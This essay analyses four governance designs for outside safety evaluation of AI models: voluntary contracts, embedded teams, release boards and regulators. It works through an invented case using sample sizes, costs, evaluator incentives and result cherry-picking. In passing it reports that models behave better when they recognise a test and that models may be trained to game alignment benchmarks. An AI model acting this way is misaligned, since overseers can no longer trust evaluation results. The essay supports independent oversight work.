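| 1% | 440 | 2 days |
| 2% | 2,050 | 8 days |
| 3.5% | 9,600 | 38 days |
| 4% | 2,500 | 10 days |
| 5% | 670 | 3 days |
| 6% | 320 | Just over 1 day |

If the true rate is 4%, the new runs would take all ten days before launch. At $20 a run for computing and expert grading, they would cost $50,000. Delay would cost the developer much more, at an assumed $2 million a day.

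Repairing the model may be a better use of the ten days than measuring it. If engineers strengthened a safeguard in five days and cut the rate to 1%, about 440 runs would probably be enough to confirm the lower rate, and the developer could launch on schedule.

The table assumes that runs are independent, but the evaluator might have asked 20 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. If the correlation between those answers were 0.2, the 200 runs would carry as much information as 71 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the interval would widen to between 1.3% and 11.4%. Adding new questions would therefore narrow the interval more than repeating the same ones.

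The same arithmetic applies to AI graders, which an evaluator with 2,500 answers to read might want to use. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if AI auditors built on the same components have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, any number of them is worth at most two independent ones.

More runs also can't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour, so even a precise estimate from 2,500 runs could differ from the rate in deployment.

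In all four designs below, the true rate is 4%, although nobody involved knows it.

### A voluntary contract

In this design, the developer invites the evaluator, can remove any non-public information from the evaluator's report, and decides alone whether to release the model. The evaluator tells its contact at the company about the finding on the day of the result. The safety team hears the next day. The chief executive hears perhaps a few days later, in one line of a briefing, and the directors may not hear about it at all.

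This contract could work very well with a conscientious developer, because engineers could start on a repair the next morning without waiting for a committee. A voluntary contract allows outside assessments to shape deployment decisions, and OpenAI states that they have shaped its own.

A less conscientious developer could repeat the test until it got a favourable result. If the true rate is 4%, a new set of 200 runs has a 31% chance of producing a measured rate of 3% or less. With three attempts, the chance of at least one such result is 67%, and the developer could report only that one. Charnock and colleagues point out that giving outsiders lasting access to the same version of a model makes such cherry-picking harder.

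On launch day, customers might read in the system card that outside testers had found a low rate of harmful answers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. But evaluators did not need its approval to publish independent tests of the released model. Under such terms, the evaluator in this case could carry out its 2,500 runs after launch and publish around day 20. It would have to pay for the runs itself, and by then people would have been using the model for ten days.

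The evaluator's main risk is losing future access. If it even asks for ten more days of testing, the developer learns that the launch is in doubt. In the incentive model, this contract does not change the gap between pf and pu, the chances of renewal after a favourable and an unfavourable report. It also keeps q, the chance of exposure, low because few people see the answers. With the earlier figures and q at 0.1, the evaluator would gain by dropping the two borderline answers.

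Under this design, an important finding can go unreported without anyone breaking a rule. A right to publish the bare result, "8 of 200", would fix much of this problem. Publishing it would reveal nothing about how the developer trains its models, and the evaluator could keep the questions and answers private. The contract could also require a senior executive to reply in writing. Neither change needs a law, but either side can refuse them, and an evaluator that insists on them may be denied access.

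### An embedded team that reports to directors

In the second design, the evaluators work inside the company. The developer can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto the report, and a committee of directors gets the unredacted version.

An embedded team may learn more on the first day than a visitor would in a week. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that the company's own test produced 11 dangerous answers in 300. The two tests combined found 19 in 500, or 3.8%, with an interval of about 2.4% to 5.9%. This result is still inconclusive, but the developer would find it harder to dismiss.

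The team may not be free to publish the engineer's figure. Under the Apollo Research terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the evaluator would need either a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own independent proof. If OpenAI declined, the evaluator could tell readers so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

With the company's computers and some help from its staff, the team might manage 500 runs a day and finish 2,500 in five days. It finds 97 dangerous answers, or 3.9%, with an interval of 3.2% to 4.7%. By day 6 the team knows that the model is over the limit, and the only extra resources needed are $50,000 and some engineers' time.

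The directors receive the report on day 7, but their committee meets monthly and its next meeting is on day 17. This design doesn't require it to meet earlier. The chief executive has the same report and can repair the model, postpone the launch, or launch as planned and explain later.

OpenAI's directors would have a legal reason to take such a report seriously, because when they make safety and security decisions they may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. A director could not properly count shareholders' losses of $2 million a day as a reason to launch, but could still argue that a delay would deprive people of a useful tool.

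The public sees a redacted report some weeks later. Some delay is reasonable, since the full report explains how to get dangerous help from the model, and Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles for its assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If the directors kept the model for internal use instead of launching it, a ban like the one in Transluce's agreement would keep the finding secret.

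This design raises q, because the directors can ask someone else to regrade the answers. But it may also raise V, the value of future access, since an embedded team has more to lose than a visiting one. At q = 0.2, the evaluator's expected loss from softening the finding is 40. The gain is 30 if V is 100 and 45 if V is 150, so deeper access can cancel the benefit of closer scrutiny. A fixed term with no renewal would remove the gain.

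SE Gyges objects that a developer can revoke its evaluators' authority. The objection is fair in the invented case, because on day 10 the evaluators have a firm result but cannot stop the launch, and their presence might even reassure customers. Without them, though, nobody would have had a firm result by then. The design needs someone who must respond to the report before launch.

### A release board that can delay

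A release board could have that duty. In this design, an ordinary outside evaluator can mark a finding as serious and send it straight to the board. The company cannot launch until the board has published a written reply, and the board can delay the launch by up to 14 days.

The board gets a one-page summary on day 1 and meets on day 3. It orders 2,500 new runs, which finish on day 13 at the normal pace. The company moves the launch from day 10 to day 14, which costs it $8 million. The result is again 97 in 2,500, so the board replies publicly that the rate is over the limit and asks for a repair. At a true rate of 4%, even this many runs had about a one in five chance of being inconclusive, and the board would then have had to use its judgement.

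The company can repair the model or try to persuade the board that the limit is too strict. It can also wait until day 24, when the board's power expires and the chief executive can launch anyway. The board's reply will be public by then, so the launch would at least be an open breach of the company's policy.

A weak board might never order the new runs. It could reply on day 3 that 4% is not significantly different from 3% and let the launch go ahead on time. The statistical claim is correct, but the result is also compatible with a rate of 7%. The developer can prevent this evasion by deciding in advance whether an inconclusive result counts for or against launch, and the evaluator should be able to publish a response to the board.

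A public reply raises q further, because after an accident journalists and lawyers would read it and ask what had happened to the two borderline answers. But a serious finding can now cost the developer millions of dollars, which may lower pu. If pu fell from 0.6 to 0.5, softening would gain the evaluator 40, against an expected loss of 50 at q = 0.25. The evaluator would still do better by being candid, but only by 10. That margin would be safer if the board, and not the executive in charge of the launch, chose next year's evaluator.

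### A pooled evaluator and a regulator

In the most independent of the four designs, a public body, rather than the developer, chooses the evaluator by lottery, pays it from a levy on the industry, receives its full report and can block the release.

The regulator and the developer learn of the 8 in 200 result on the same day, and the regulator puts the launch on hold the next day. It assigns a second team to repeat the test with new questions. The team needs two weeks to learn the company's systems and ten days for 2,500 runs. The developer then has ten days to challenge the facts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a formal chance to correct errors, as long as it does not let the company influence the conclusions. The regulator decides on day 40, so the launch is 30 days late, at a cost of $60 million. The public learns of the hold immediately and later receives the decision, including the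 reasons and the rate but not the test questions.

The evaluator risks little because its next assignment does not depend on this report (pu equals pf). Its staff may still hope for jobs at the developer. They may also become too strict, as an outside release board may, and count both borderline answers as dangerous. The second team's work is a partial check on this.

The developer can repair the model, appeal, or lobby for a higher limit. It will probably also become more guarded. When one remark can delay a launch by a month, lawyers will want to check every answer, and the engineer will not mention the 11 in 300 result informally. A regulator can demand the records of that test, but only if it suspects they exist.

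A more basic objection is that the measurements are too weak to justify a block. Cotra warns that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She is writing about the loss of human control, which is harder to measure than dangerous answers about biology. Still, a legal limit of 3% would give every developer a reason to train for the regulator's test. Secret questions that change every year would help, as would a rule that a block lapses after, say, 60 days unless the regulator confirms it with new evidence.

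### The tradeoffs side by side

| Tradeoff | Voluntary contract | Embedded team | Release board | Pool and regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour against confidentiality | Secrets are safe, but the finding can disappear | Directors read everything, and the public gets a redacted version | The public gets the board's reply, perhaps without the evidence | The regulator reads everything and publishes its reasons |
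| Depth of access against closeness | Brief access, with little time to make friends | The deepest access and daily contact | Depends on the evaluator's own contract | Access by law, but each new team starts with little knowledge |
| Binding force against willingness to share | No force, so staff have less to fear from talking | Force only through the directors | A short delay, and some caution among staff | A block, and lawyers at every meeting |
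| Speed against rigour | Launch on time after 200 runs | 2,500 runs before launch | 2,500 runs and four days' delay | 2,500 runs by a second team and 30 days' delay |
| Independence against scarce expertise | The developer can pick the best specialists or the most lenient | A few groups serve several competing developers | The board needs members who understand the evidence and can resist the chief executive | Conflict rules may leave only two or three qualified teams |

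Speed and rigour conflict less than they appear to, because most of the delay from rigour in this case comes from testing so late. If the evaluator had found the problem 40 days before launch, 2,500 runs could have been completed under every design without any delay.

The conflict between binding force and willingness to share is harder to avoid. Even a regulator that can compel a developer to hand over documents can't make an engineer volunteer a worry nobody has asked about.

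### Combining the designs

One way to ease that conflict is to have separate teams find problems and measure them. An embedded team with broad access but no power over the launch would look for weaknesses and talk to staff. A second team, assigned and paid by a pool, would measure any serious problems the first team found. This also makes better use of scarce experts, because discovering what to test takes rarer skills than running and grading a defined test. For subjects that no single group can cover, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia.

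Both teams would report to a release board that had to reply, and the regulator would get copies. In the invented case, the board and the regulator would hear about the 8 in 200 on day 1, and engineers would start on a repair. If they finished on day 6, the pool's team could put about 440 new questions to the repaired model by day 8. If the rate was near 1%, the board could publish its reply on day 9 and the company could launch on day 10. Nobody would have to settle whether the old version was over the limit. The regulator would use its power to block only if the repair failed and the developer still wanted to launch.

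The combination would still have a weak point if the developer could have one version tested and launch another. The pool's team should record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, and someone outside the company should check that fingerprint against the model customers get.

A developer could set up most of this without a new law, but only a law could give the regulator the power to block a release. The developer could give its embedded team a fixed term, let an industry fund assign the second team, and publish its rule for inconclusive results. It could also promise not to launch before the board replies, though it could later change the board's charter.
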